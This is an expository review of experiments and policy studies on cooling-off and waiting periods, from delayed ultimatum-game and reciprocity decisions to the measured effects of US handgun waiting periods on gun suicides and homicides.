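In *Cooling-Off in Negotiations*, Oechssler, Roider and Schmitz (2008) recruited 1,250 people over the internet and used a much longer delay. Proposers could offer only an equal split or an 8:2 split. Responders answered straight away and then learned that they would get an email 24 hours later letting them change their answer. As with a cooling-off right, the first answer stood if the responder did nothing. About 93 percent of responders with an unequal offer returned to the decision page.

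Of the 94 responders who played for cash and faced an 8:2 offer, 40 rejected it at first and 37 rejected it a day later. Other pairs played for tickets in a lottery with six prizes of 500 euros. Each ticket was worth 1 euro on average, so accepting 2 tickets gave a responder about a 0.4 percent chance of a prize. Of the 112 responders who faced an 8:2 offer in tickets, 31 rejected it at first and 23 rejected it a day later. Oechssler and colleagues conclude that cooling off works when people perceive the stakes as high.

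That conclusion may be too strong. In the cash version, nine responders switched to accepting and six to rejecting. In the lottery version, eleven switched to accepting and three to rejecting. The lottery result is significant at the 5 percent level on the one-sided test that Oechssler and colleagues used, but a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.06. Among people who had rejected at first, about 35 percent changed their minds in the lottery version and 23 percent in the cash version. With so few people, that gap could easily be due to chance.

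The lottery may also have affected decisions by appealing to people's taste for long shots. Participants took a test of three questions with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together, and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. People who got at most one question right initially rejected the 8:2 offer more than twice as often when it was in cash as when it was in lottery tickets. People who got two or three right showed no such difference. If the lottery had simply raised the stakes, one might expect it to affect them too.

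The responders' later explanations suggest that many of them changed their minds by thinking. Nine of the eleven who switched to accepting in the lottery version said something like two tickets are better than none. Another responder attributed the first rejection to "my desire to pay player A back" but said reason won in the end. After a day, people with unfair offers still reported more anger than people with fair ones, and lottery players reported about as much as cash players, so some responders seem to have accepted while still annoyed. The questionnaire covered only feelings at the final decision, so it can't show how much anger had already faded.

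Neo, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *The effects of time delay in reciprocity games*, also found fewer rejections after a delay. In a follow-up experiment, delay was associated with more satisfaction and less disappointment, as one would expect if people were calming down. But the more satisfied responders became, the more likely they were to reject the offer, so the delay can't have reduced rejections simply by making people feel better.

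### Distraction and rumination

A ten-minute delay in Maastricht had a much larger effect than a day's delay online, which is odd. The difference in waiting time can't explain this unless anger came back. The stakes can't explain it either, because the Maastricht responders were playing for a euro or two in cash, and Oechssler and colleagues found almost no effect with stakes like these.

Fewer people rejected the offer online, so a delay could reverse fewer rejections. About 43 percent of the online responders playing for cash rejected the 8:2 offer at first, compared with 84 percent of the Maastricht students who were offered 2 euros and could answer at once.

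The online responders had also already given an answer, while the Maastricht students had not. People often dislike reversing themselves, and Oechssler and colleagues acknowledge that this may have hidden part of the effect of cooling. If this explains the difference in results, a wait before a choice will change more decisions than a chance to cancel afterwards, even if both give people the same time to calm down.

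What people did during the delay may matter too. Grimm and Mengel kept their responders busy with questions, while the online responders had a day to themselves. Some of them may have spent part of it ruminating on their grievance. That could revive their anger, as Loewenstein suggested, and a longer wait would leave more time for it. The page for the final decision also restated the proposer's offer, which could have reminded them of the insult.

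Grimm and Mengel's questionnaires offer a weak test of this. One asked harmless questions, such as the student's favourite colour, another resembled an intelligence test, and a third asked for opinions on social justice, which might have kept students thinking about a stingy offer. Students accepted low offers about equally often whichever questionnaire they filled in. But only about 14 responders filled in each one, and fewer still had received a low offer, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

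Neither team told participants to brood. A better test would give two groups the same insulting offer and the same wait, but give one group an absorbing task and tell the other to think about the proposer. One online responder who switched to accepting reported thinking less about player A the second time and only about himself, as the rumination account would predict. But this is only one remark, and he may have stopped thinking about player A because he was no longer angry.

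The distinction matters for laws because a waiting period doesn't give a gun buyer a task, such as a questionnaire, to occupy him. If he spends the time brooding, a visit from his sister might help more than extending the wait from three days to ten.

### A low wage, four weeks later

A grievance at work can last much longer than a bargaining session. *Does Reciprocity Persist Over Time?* (Gagnon and Noussair, 2016) reports three experiments in the Netherlands and the United States in which one participant played an employer and two played workers. The employer chose a wage, and each worker then chose how much effort to give. In the experiment in Tucson, Arizona, each unit of effort cost the worker 25 cents and earned the employer $2.50, so a worker could punish a stingy employer by holding back effort and save money by doing so. One worker had to decide within three hours of the session,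 while the other decided four weeks later, after a reminder of the wage.

In all three experiments, workers who decided within hours gave more effort for higher wages. After four weeks, the link between wages and effort was weaker in each experiment and remained statistically significant in only one. Average effort was about the same after either delay. In a later version, *Reciprocity Under Brief and Long-Time Delays* (2020), Gagnon and Noussair attribute the weakening to workers with low wages. This is roughly consistent with people who felt cheated no longer wanting to punish the employer.

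In Tucson the researchers also filmed the workers and used software to estimate anger from their facial expressions. Workers who looked angrier on learning their wage gave less effort if they decided within hours. Four weeks later, that early anger no longer predicted their effort.

This seems to be better evidence of cooling than the ultimatum games provide, because it connects a measure of anger to a later choice. But Gagnon and Noussair also found that workers who knew they would decide a month later were less angry about a low wage when they first received it. Some of the difference therefore came from milder initial anger, not from four weeks of cooling. Perhaps people get less angry when they can't respond to an insult immediately. If so, a waiting period that people know about in advance could reduce their anger before the wait begins, which a surprise delay, such as the one in the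 online ultimatum game, couldn't do.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The effect of wages on effort differed between the two delays by a statistically significant amount in only one of the three experiments. Workers in the delayed group were also more likely to drop out (12.5 percent against 7.7 percent in Tucson), and those who had lost interest in the employer may have been especially likely to leave.

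### From an unfair offer to a quarrel

All of these experiments used mild provocations. A student who receives 1 euro out of 10 loses nothing she had before, and the money comes from a stranger rather than a family member. A stronger feeling could make a delay more valuable, because there is more of it to subside, or it could make the same delay useless, because the feeling outlasts it. Researchers can't tell which from these games, and they can't ethically make people as angry as a family quarrel might.

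The sums were also small. If people think harder about choices that matter more, a delay might help someone deciding whether to shoot his brother more than someone deciding whether to reject 2 euros. The lottery game was an attempt to test this cheaply, but an accepted offer was still worth only 2 euros on average.

Most of the players were also young and educated. All the Maastricht players were undergraduates, and 90 percent of the online players were university students, with an average age of 24. The experiments on craving included regular smokers but tested predictions and the sense of time, not whether a delay changes what people do.

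Asking people to imagine being furious and say what they would do after three days might avoid the ethical problem, but the empathy gap makes their answers hard to trust, since people are usually calm when they imagine a hot state. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* applies the same reasoning to disgusting food and predicts that people will pay more to avoid eating it when the choice is real than when it is hypothetical.

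## Experiments that make people wait before choosing

The responders in the bargaining games had a reason to be angry. If a wait also changes the choices of people whom nobody has insulted, cooling anger can't explain that change. Imas and colleagues tested this with choices about chores and flour. People who waited did choose differently, in a way that is also hard to explain by present bias.

### An hour to think about chores

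The first study deliberately used dull work. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, 122 people agreed to spend about three hours on the study for $20. They counted the zeros in tables of 150 zeros and ones. Each table took about a minute, and they couldn't move on until they had the right answer. Each person decided how to split the tables between two consecutive one-hour work periods.

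Postponing usually meant more work. On the steepest terms, a person could do 40 tables in the first period, 60 in the second, or a mixture. On the other terms, people could replace 40 early tables with 50, 45 or 40 late ones. Doing the work early didn't end the study sooner, because each period ran for the full hour and people had any remaining time to themselves. The researchers picked one of each person's choices at random and made them carry it out.

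The four groups differed only in when they saw the terms, when they chose and when the work began.

| Group | Sees the terms | Chooses | Work begins | Average tables put first (out of 40) | Choices that put all the work first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | At the start | At the start | At once | 30.4 | 46% |
| Waiting Period | At the start | After an hour | After an hour | 35.4 | 73% |
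| Delay Control | After an hour | After an hour | After an hour | 29.1 | 45% |
| Commit | At the start | At the start | After an hour | 31.6 | 48% |

Under the usual model of present bias, the Immediate and Waiting Period groups should have chosen alike, because both chose just as the work was about to begin. Instead, the group that had waited chose to do about five more tables first.

The people who waited put significantly more work first than the Commit group, whose plan was binding. If they had simply made a plan during the free hour, while the work was still in the future, and kept to it, they should have done no better than that group. Imas and colleagues write that committing in advance recovered 40 percent of the effect of waiting. Their own averages suggest about a quarter (1.25 extra tables against 5.05), and the difference between Commit and Immediate was small enough to be chance.

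Rest or practice at waiting cannot explain the result either, because the Delay Control group had the same free hour and then chose much as the Immediate group had. Only the Waiting Period group had an hour between seeing the terms and settling the choice, so the effect seems to come from having time with the choice in mind.

Imas and colleagues conclude that people used the hour to deliberate, but nobody observed them doing so. In the exit survey, participants described cooking, watching television, listening to music and reading. They may have thought about the choice now and then while doing these things.

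The effect was large compared with how much people's choices varied, but it saved them little work. On the steepest terms, people who waited did an average of about two and a half fewer tables in total, which saved them about two and a half minutes. The Immediate and Waiting Period groups were also small, with only 60 people between them.

The gap between the Waiting Period and Delay Control groups was largest when 40 early tables became 40 late ones, at about ten tables, compared with about five on the other terms. This doesn't fit the deliberation account well, because postponing added no work on those terms, so thinking it over should have made no difference. The result may be chance, given the small numbers. Or people who have had a chore on their minds for an hour may want to get it over with.

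At home, people could also have asked somebody for advice during the hour. Imas and colleagues therefore repeated the Immediate and Waiting Period conditions with 72 people in a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. Research assistants watched the participants, who could only stream videos or read. The researchers excluded one person who tried to use a phone. Those who waited again put about four more tables of work first, and the share of choices that put all the work first rose from 30 to 56 percent.

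Right after choosing, the laboratory participants answered puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem, which they had not been shown in advance. People who had waited solved an average of 2.00 of the three standard puzzles, compared with 1.97 for people who had not waited. The hour had not made people more careful in general, which supports the idea that the wait mattered because they had the particular choice in mind. But the laboratory study had no Delay Control or Commit group, so the case against present bias still rests mainly on the online study.

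### Flour in Bukavu

Imas and colleagues also worked with a small family grocery in Bukavu, in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo. They gave 258 customers a coupon for cassava flour, a staple food there. Some could exchange it that day for one bag, the next day for two, and so on up to five. For the others, the schedule started a day later. Of the customers who could redeem the coupon immediately, 25 percent took the single bag on the first possible day, compared with 9 percent of those who had to wait.

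The groups differed in more than the wait. Customers who could redeem at once were already in the shop, while the others had to come back even for the first bag. Customers who doubted that the shop would honour the coupon later also had a reason to take the flour immediately, which only the first group could do. Imas and colleagues point out that most of these customers came to the shop every day, and the result held when they accounted for distance from the shop and trust in other people. They still treat the study as a supplement to the other two.

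Among customers who held on past the first possible day, those who had been made to wait redeemed 0.73 days sooner than those who had not. Imas and colleagues attribute this to selection, since people who resist a bag of flour they could have today are unusually patient. That may be so, but it doesn't affect the average over all customers. The assumption most favourable to the wait is that everyone in the immediate group who held on got all five bags. That group would then average 4.0 bags and the waiting group 3.98, and under any less generous assumption the waiting group falls further behind. So the wait cut the number of customers who settled for the minimum, but it doesn't seem to have brought customers more flour overall.

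### A blurred view of later

If present bias doesn't explain why waiting helped, something else must have made the immediate choices worse. Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson (the same Laibson who modeled present bias) have suggested that people may look impatient because they can't picture later outcomes clearly. Imas and colleagues adapt their model. A person imagines how a later reward will feel, knows that the picture is unreliable, and so pulls it towards a prior guess, which the model sets at zero. On average a later reward then counts for a fraction D of its true value, where

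D = 1 / (1 + noise variance ÷ prior variance)

The noise variance measures how unreliable the picture is, and the prior variance measures how widely the person thinks such rewards range.

If the first ratio is 0.43, D is 0.7, and the woman who can have 80 today or 100 next week treats the 100 as 70. She takes the 80, just as she would with present bias of β = 0.7. If she pictures the later reward a second time, independently of the first, and averages the two, the noise variance halves and D rises to about 0.82. The 100 now counts for about 82, so she waits for it, although her tastes haven't changed and nobody has told her anything new.

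This would explain why committing in advance had so little effect. The Commit group chose an hour before the work but had no more time than the Immediate group to imagine it. It also fits the kind of mistake people made. The Immediate group scheduled three quarters of the work early, so it wasn't especially impatient. When offered 40 tables early or 35 late, 56 percent of that group chose the 40. Fewer people chose the 40 after a wait, both online and in the laboratory. Neither drop was statistically significant, but both were towards less work, even though that meant postponing it.

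In the model, people are impatient only because their prior guess about the value of later rewards is so low. Someone who expected later rewards to be wonderful would overvalue them when she pictured them only vaguely, and thinking would make her more inclined to take the earlier 80.

In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber (2021) asked people to choose between sooner and later payments, either restaurant vouchers or imaginary sums of money, and then to say how sure they were that their choice reflected what the later payment was worth to them. People expressed some doubt about 75 to 80 percent of their decisions. Those in doubt valued payments one and two years away similarly.

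Enke and Graeber explain this by proposing that a person's answer is an average of the value she would reach by thinking perfectly clearly and a middling default she falls back on when unsure. Suppose clear thinking would lead her to value 100 in a month at 98 now, and 100 in ten years at 40. If her default is 60 and she gives it half the weight, she'll say 79 and 50, so she looks very impatient about the month and rather patient about the ten years. When Enke and Graeber distracted people with an addition task, participants' answers shifted in the same way, showing more impatience over short delays and less over very long ones.

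They didn't test waiting periods, but their account implies that if a wait clears up doubt, it should make people more patient about next month and less patient about the distant future. A rule that made people think for a week before choosing a pension might lead some of them to save less.

Many people seem to know that their judgement is unreliable. Enke and Graeber gave participants unexpected advice from a poll of economists, who recommended the most patient choice available. People who had expressed doubt were twice as likely as the others to revise their decision toward the more patient choice. Someone who simply preferred the earlier payment would have had no reason to follow the advice.

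Present bias still helps explain these choices. Doubt did not predict whether people became more impatient when the earlier payment was available immediately, which is the usual sign of present bias. Adding doubt to Enke and Graeber's model improved its fit twice as much as adding present bias did, but the model fitted best with both.

### How strong is present bias?

From their online data, Imas and colleagues estimated that present bias made later effort count for 0.91 as much as immediate effort, and that choosing without a wait multiplied this by a further 0.84. The difference between the two estimates is barely significant, so the evidence that choosing without a wait has the larger effect is weaker than the evidence that both effects exist.

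Their estimate of present bias is typical. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, pooled 220 estimates of β from 28 articles on experiments in which people split money or some other reward or burden between dates. They found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely, and researchers seem to have been modestly more likely to report strong present bias. *Temptation* reports that the meta-analysis's corrected average β is between 0.90 and 0.99 for tasks, with no evidence of present bias for money. The result for money may be weak evidence about temptation, since few people spend a small payment on the day they get it.

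With β at 0.9, the woman would value next week's 100 at 90, so she would turn down the 80 even without a mandated delay. If present bias is usually that weak, it can't be the main reason to delay people's choices.

These experiments may measure present bias badly because researchers commonly ask for many choices and carry out one at random, so each choice has only a small chance of counting. *Temptation* describes an experiment in which people divided 360 rows of counting between one Wednesday and the next. The estimate of β was 0.90 when each decision had a 10 percent chance of taking effect, but 0.28 when people knew their decision would take effect. Someone with a β of 0.28 would take anything worth more than 28 today over 100 next week.

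An older experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which *Temptation* cites, supports the same conclusion. It asked people to choose between $50 now and $55 in four weeks, both imaginary. When both payments were certain, 82 percent preferred the $50. When each had only a 50 percent chance of being paid, 39 percent did.

An estimate of 0.28 is far below most others and needs to be replicated. But Imas and colleagues also carried out only one randomly chosen decision per person, so their participants may have felt little temptation. If so, their results understate present bias, and waiting without commitment may work less well against a real temptation than it did in their experiment with tables of zeros.

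### Wanting what one has waited for

In *When waiting to choose increases patience*, Dai and Fishbach (2013) found that longer waits had larger effects, which they attributed to people placing more value on what they have waited for. In their first study, 84 students chose between a chance to win $50 and the same chance to win $55 twenty days later. The share choosing the $55 was 31 percent when the $50 was three days away and 56 percent when it was thirty days away. Another group saw the options when the $50 was thirty days away but had to wait 27 days before choosing. By then the $50 was three days away, and 86 percent chose the $55.

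Waiting therefore had a larger effect than choosing in advance, as in the study with the tables of zeros. Dai and Fishbach think that people who have waited for something infer that it is worth having. In their view, valuing the whole category more makes the decision matter more, so people think harder about the options and see a bigger difference between a good version and a better one. In a study with two models of iPod, students who had waited said they would pay $5.53 more for the better model. Students who chose without waiting, between models available equally soon, said they would pay $3.39 more. The difference between the two groups fell just short of statistical significance.

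Their account oddly predicts that if waiting makes people value a thing more, it should make them *less* patient when only one thing is on offer and they can pay to get it sooner.

Dai and Fishbach tested this with 239 students without making them wait. They asked half of the students how long it had been since they last ate Godiva chocolate, to make them feel as if they had been waiting for it. Some students chose between a small box soon and a large box later. Among them, 66 percent of those asked the question picked the large box, compared with 38 percent of those not asked. Other students could get one box free in 48 days or pay $3 to get it in six days. In this group, only 52 percent of those asked the question chose to wait, compared with 70 percent of those not asked.

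Extra time to deliberate can't explain this, because the question didn't give anyone more time. But it's not clear that the question made people feel they had waited. It may just have made them crave chocolate. Dai and Fishbach checked this with 27 other students and report a significant difference in how long they felt they had been waiting (t = 2.42), but the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply a t-statistic of about 1.6, which would not be significant.

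The Delay Control group doesn't settle the matter, because Dai and Fishbach's account would also predict no effect there. The group's members waited an hour without knowing the terms, so they had no particular options to grow fond of. That account fits the chores less naturally, since people don't usually grow fond of counting zeros, though they might have come to value the free time more. Imas and colleagues object that a student who waits 27 days can talk to friends or learn something relevant, a problem their own one-hour wait in a supervised room largely avoids.

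The difference between the two accounts matters for most legal waiting periods. A person at a gun shop is usually deciding whether to buy a gun, not choosing between a small one now and a large one next month. He might decide against it if he deliberates during the wait, but if the wait only makes him value the gun more, he'll come back more eager to buy it.

### A pause before opening an app

A much shorter pause can also change a choice. People install the phone app one sec to stop themselves from mindlessly opening certain other apps. When they tap one of those apps, one sec shows a message inviting them to reflect, makes them wait briefly and lets them turn back. In *Directing smartphone use through the self-nudge app one sec* (2023), 280 users followed for six weeks turned back 36 percent of the time.

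Those figures can't show which of the three features caused the effect, so the researchers tested them separately in an online experiment. The experiment had 500 participants, according to *Boosting digital agency through a self-nudge app*, a summary of a dissertation that includes the work. The option to turn back had the strongest effect on how often people went on to watch social media clips. The pause alone also reduced viewing, but the message inviting people to reflect did not.

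This doesn't rule out a role for deliberation. Being told to think is different from having an hour to do it, and a person who opens an app out of habit may have little to think through. Once the pause interrupts the habit, she needs only an easy way to stop, which a waiting period usually offers and a cooling-off right does not. The app's users had also chosen to be interrupted, whereas people under a mandatory wait have not.

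### Setting limits for someone else

If people expect a wait to improve decisions, they might give others more freedom after a wait. Grossmann tested this with 2,702 Americans, each of whom could cap the number of boxes a stranger could open in the game with 25 boxes and a curveball.

The rule-makers thought that a player should open about 10 boxes, but the cap they set averaged 17.5. Giving the player a day to think barely changed the cap, which averaged 17.7 boxes with the extra day and 17.4 when he had to decide on the spot. With so many respondents, Grossmann can be fairly confident that a day raised the cap by no more than about one box.

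Yet the rule-makers predicted that the average player would open 12.2 boxes on the spot and 11.1 after a day. Waiting would then make players more cautious but no richer, because opening 12 or 13 boxes earns the most on average. The change would be an improvement only if the rule-makers are right that people should take less risk.

In another version, the rule-makers could impose the one-day wait themselves, and 39 percent did. The wait didn't lengthen the study, which took two days either way. Those who imposed it set about the same cap as those who didn't, so they were using the wait in addition to the cap, not instead of it. Grossmann suggests that people see a wait as a remedy for ordinary players who go slightly too far, and a cap as protection against the reckless few. He can't confirm this, because he asked only what the average player would do.

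He also warns that opening boxes is a cold, calculating risk, and that people might trust a delay more when the choice is emotional, such as buying a gun. The experiment can't show whether waiting a day made anyone more cautious, because only four people played, one under each version of the rules.

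## Firearm waiting periods and deaths

American states have introduced and repealed waiting periods for guns at different times, and researchers treat these changes as natural experiments. Public Health Law Research, a programme at Temple University, reports that Hahn and colleagues reviewed seven early studies in 2005 and could not tell whether waiting periods worked, because the findings were inconsistent or statistically insignificant.

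Later studies could examine more law changes. In *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020), the research organisation RAND rated the evidence that waiting periods reduce gun suicides and total homicides as "moderate", one step below its top rating, "supportive". RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) gives the top rating to findings about only three of 18 kinds of gun law, none of them waiting periods. RAND published a fourth edition of the underlying review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, in July 2024. A summary of RAND's findings on We Are The Mighty, a military website, still lists the rating for waiting periods as moderate. The studies' results are much more consistent for suicide than for homicide.

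### Comparing changes between states

A state with a waiting period may have fewer suicides for reasons unrelated to the wait. According to The Trace (2020), a news outlet that covers gun violence, RAND therefore disregarded studies that only compared states at one point in time and counted studies of how deaths changed after some states introduced a wait and others didn't. The usual method for such studies is difference-in-differences.

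Suppose state A introduces a waiting period, and its gun suicides fall 20 percent, from 10 to 8 per 100,000 people. Some of that drop might have happened without the law. Over the same years, state B has no waiting period, and its gun suicides fall 10 percent, from 5 to 4.5 per 100,000. If A's rate would also have fallen 10 percent without the law, it would have been 9. It was 8, so the law appears to have reduced gun suicides by about 11 percent.

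The method accounts for lasting differences between the states, such as B's lower rate, and for changes that affect both. It assumes that without the law, deaths in A would have changed in the same proportion as deaths in B. Researchers can partly check this by comparing how deaths changed in the two states before the law. But if A also introduced background checks in the same year, the 11 percent would be the combined effect of the wait and the checks.

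### Seventeen percent fewer gun homicides

*Handgun Waiting Periods Reduce Gun Deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) applied this method to every change in state waiting periods from 1970 to 2014. It estimates that a waiting period reduces gun homicides by about 17 percent, or 36 deaths a year in an average state, and gun suicides by 7 to 11 percent. Homicides without guns did not change significantly, so killers don't seem to have switched to other weapons.

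Many of the law changes came from the federal Brady Act, which took effect in February 1994. It required background checks on handgun buyers and imposed a five-day wait to give local police time to run them. In November 1998 an instant computer check replaced the wait. Ludwig and Cook's *Homicide and Suicide Rates* (2000), the first major study of the act, compared the states that had to change their procedures with those that already met the requirements. The only significant effect was a fall in gun suicides among people aged 55 or older.

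Luca and colleagues object that this comparison put many states in the wrong group. Some of the states that Ludwig and Cook counted as gaining a wait already had one, and others never needed one because they used instant checks. Luca and colleagues reclassified 16 states and found that the Brady wait reduced gun homicides by 17 percent and gun suicides by 6 percent.

The reclassification also helps separate the effect of the wait from that of the background check. Under it, 19 states gained both a wait and a background check because of the act, and another eight gained a check but no new wait. If the check were responsible for the fall in deaths, deaths should have fallen in those eight states too. The estimated fall in gun homicides during the Brady years is about 17 percent after controlling for background checks, but without that control it is about 10 percent and could easily be due to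 chance. The Brady result therefore depends a good deal on what happened in eight states. The longer study has more evidence for separating the two effects, because many states dropped their waits after 1998 but kept the checks.

In an earlier version of *Impulse Purchases, Gun Ownership, and Homicides* (2023), Koenig and Schindler describe Luca and colleagues as having evaluated waiting periods and background checks jointly. This seems unfair, because Luca and colleagues estimated a separate effect for background checks and found almost none on gun homicides. But local police with five days to investigate may find things that an instant check misses, in which case some of the apparent effect of the wait comes from better information.

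Permits cause a similar problem. Luca and colleagues count a state as having a waiting period if it requires a permit for handgun sales, since permits take time to obtain. But permits can also screen buyers. North Carolina's required a court clerk to certify that the applicant was of "good moral character". When Luca and colleagues added a separate variable for permits, the waiting-period effect on gun homicides stayed at about 18 percent. But permits were associated with a further 10 to 18 percent fall in gun suicides, larger than the 6 to 8 percent attributed to waits in the same models. Paperwork and screening may therefore matter at least as much as time.

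### Is the homicide effect too large?

In *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, Edwards, Nesson and colleagues (2018) studied changes in waiting periods and permits from 1990 to 2013 and found no statistically significant effect on homicide. Their university, the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in a press release that waiting periods "do not prevent homicides", which overstates the result. In the working-paper version, the estimate with full controls is a fall of about 5 percent in gun homicides, with a margin of error from a fall of about 11 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. This range is hard to reconcile with a 17 percent fall, but it leaves room for a smaller benefit.

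Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies treat trends. Edwards and colleagues let each state have its own trend in homicide, in case states that adopted waiting periods were already becoming safer. When Luca and colleagues did the same, their estimates ranged from 12 to 18 percent, depending on the other controls, so they conclude that differing trends don't explain their result. But they also estimate that, compared with earlier years, gun homicides were already about 4 percent lower two years before a waiting period began and 7 percent lower the year before. Neither figure is statistically significant, but together they suggest a decline that began before the law took effect.

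Edwards and colleagues tested whether past deaths predicted new delay laws. Past homicide rates did so in 12 of 27 tests, while past suicide rates did so in only 2, about as many as one would expect by chance. States with higher homicide rates were *less* likely to adopt a delay. Edwards and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what one would see if legislators were responding to a wave of murders. Even so, comparing homicide rates is riskier than comparing suicide rates, because homicide might already have been falling when a state passed its law, and the continued fall could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

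The proposed mechanisms also make a 17 percent reduction in gun homicides hard to explain. Edwards and colleagues distinguish a "cooling off" effect, in which the wait interrupts a plan to kill, from a "fewer guns" effect, in which the wait discourages people from buying guns. They cite a survey in which about 80 percent of offenders said they had obtained their guns through secondary or illegal markets, where a waiting period at a gun shop has no direct effect. If killers get their guns in similar ways, and only some of those who buy from dealers do so days before the killing, cooling off could prevent only a small share of gun homicides. Fewer sales could eventually reduce the number of guns available to steal or resell, but this should happen slowly because guns last for decades. Luca and colleagues, however, found nearly the full reduction within a year.

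Luca and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for every factor that affected violence differently across states, such as policing, drug use and exposure to lead. Their main reply is that the Brady years and the full 45 years give similar results. This is some support, but the two results aren't independent, because the Brady years are part of the 45 and contribute many of the law changes.

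### The rush to buy guns after Sandy Hook

Koenig and Schindler studied a period when demand for guns changed rather than the laws, so they didn't have to account for why states change their laws. After Barack Obama's re-election in November 2012 and the shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School that December, Americans bought guns in record numbers, some because they feared new restrictions and others because they wanted protection. Koenig and Schindler compared states that already had a purchase delay with states that didn't during the six-month rush.

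In the earlier version of the paper, handgun sales, measured by background checks, were 14 percent lower in states with delays than the pattern in other states would predict. People in both groups of states searched Google for guns about equally often, so a lack of interest doesn't seem to explain the difference. Homicide rates were about 2 percent lower in the published version and 3 percent lower in the earlier one. The earlier version attributes the whole difference in homicides to gun homicides.

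The mechanism differs from the one in the quarrel between brothers because most people who bought guns during the rush probably had no plan to hurt anyone. Koenig and Schindler explain the fall in sales with a model of projection bias and present bias. A consumer with neither bias would hardly mind waiting a few days for something that lasts for decades, so a large effect from a short wait suggests impulse buying. But hassle could also explain part of the fall.

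The additional killings in states without delays mostly arose from arguments. Women died mainly at home and men mainly elsewhere. This suggests that a waiting period can prevent a shooting long after the wait is over, if it stops someone from buying a gun that would have been at hand in a later argument. The evidence for this is thin. Edwards and colleagues found no effect on killings by spouses and other intimate partners, where one would expect a delay to matter most.

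### Why suicide is a clearer test

When a waiting period prevents a homicide, the reason may be only that the intended victim left town. That can't explain a prevented suicide, which involves no separate victim. Background checks are also a less likely explanation, because many people in crisis have no criminal record that would block a sale.

The crisis is often short as well. Donohue, Cai and Ravi (2023), in *Age and Suicide Impulsivity*, cite research in which heightened suicidal thinking lasted a few hours on average. Edwards and colleagues cite a study in which 70 percent of people who survived nearly fatal attempts said they had deliberated for less than an hour. Survivors may differ from people who die, and they were calmer when they recalled the crisis than when they were in it. Most people who survive an attempt eventually die of something else, so getting someone through a crisis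 usually prevents a suicide instead of postponing it.

Edwards and colleagues found that a purchase delay reduces gun suicides by 2 to 5 percent. The effect is limited because a delay can interrupt a suicide only if the person is trying to buy a gun at the time. In a study in Tennessee and Washington, about 5 percent of people who died by gun suicide used a gun obtained within the previous two weeks. In New Hampshire, at least 8 percent used one bought or rented within the previous week. If these figures are typical, delays could not reduce gun suicides by much more than 5 or 10 percent, even if they worked every time. The 5 percent figure may be too low for states without waiting periods, since Tennessee and Washington both had them at around that time.

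By this calculation, Edwards and colleagues' estimates are about as large as a cooling-off effect would be. The 11 percent at the top of Luca and colleagues' range seems too high, unless waiting periods also prevent suicides by keeping some people from ever owning a gun.

### The crisis passing or the second trip

A suicidal person might not collect a gun because the crisis has passed, or because returning to the shop is too much effort. Comparing waits of different lengths might help show which reason matters, because even a one-day wait requires a second trip, but the wait must be longer than the crisis to give it time to pass. Edwards and colleagues found no significant additional benefit from waits of a week or more and concluded that long waits may be unnecessary. But their estimate of that benefit, a further 4 percent reduction in gun suicides, is larger than the effect of having any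 delay at all, and is too imprecise to show whether the extra days help. Even a clear result would not separate the effect of time from the effect of the extra effort, because the shortest wait in their data was 48 hours, longer than most crises appear to last.

Suicides by other methods give a better clue to why waiting helps. Someone put off only by the trip is still in crisis and might turn to another method, while someone whose crisis has passed would not. If other suicides don't rise when gun suicides fall, that supports the idea that waiting helps because the crisis passes.

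Edwards and colleagues found no significant rise in suicides by other means. Their data averaged 7.4 gun suicides and 5.5 other suicides per 100,000 people. If everyone whom the wait kept from gun suicide had died by suicide another way, other suicides would have risen by about 3 percent. With full controls, they estimate a fall of 1.7 percent, with a margin of error that extends to a rise of about 1.4 percent. It therefore looks unlikely that all of those people died by other means, but the data can't rule out that nearly half did. The estimated 1.6 percent fall in total suicides is not statistically significant.

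When Luca and colleagues allowed for each state's own trend along with their other controls, the reduction in gun suicides nearly disappeared, and non-gun suicides rose by about 5 percent. They describe the suicide result as sensitive to the choice of model. Edwards and colleagues also allowed for state trends and still found fewer gun suicides, so trends alone can't explain the disagreement. The two studies cover different years and use different controls.

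### Age and a flaw in the older method

States adopted waiting periods in different years, which can bias difference-in-differences estimates. When state B introduces a wait, the standard method may compare it with state A, which introduced one years before. Suppose A's wait first cut its death rate from 10 to 8, but the effect is fading and the rate rises to 9 just as B's new law cuts B's rate from 10 to 9. B's rate has fallen by 10 percent while A's has risen by 12.5 percent, so B's law appears to have cut deaths by 20 percent, twice its true effect. If the effect in A were growing instead, the comparison would understate the effect of B's law.

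Donohue and colleagues avoided this by comparing each group of states that changed its law only with states that never did. They used county records from 1987 to 2019 and also ran the standard comparison on nearly the same data to show how much the method matters.

| Age | Fall in gun suicides, standard method | Fall in gun suicides, corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| All adults 21 and over | 7.0% | 3.3% |
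| 21 to 34 | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 35 to 54 | 10.3% | 2.7% |
| 55 and over | 5.7% | 2.4% |

The corrected figure for all adults is close to Edwards and colleagues' estimate, and the standard figure matches the low end of Luca and colleagues' range. Donohue and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have overstated the benefit for this reason. They didn't study homicide, so it isn't clear how much the same correction would shrink the 17 percent estimate.

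Donohue and colleagues conclude that waits mainly help young adults, because young people act more impulsively when suicidal. The corrected effects for the two older groups are not statistically significant. They report that the effect on the young is significantly larger, but the standard errors in their table suggest that the difference could be due to chance unless the errors in the estimates are closely correlated. Their separate estimates for each age from 21 to 85 are better evidence. In these, the reduction shrinks steadily from about 9 percent among the youngest to zero at around 75.

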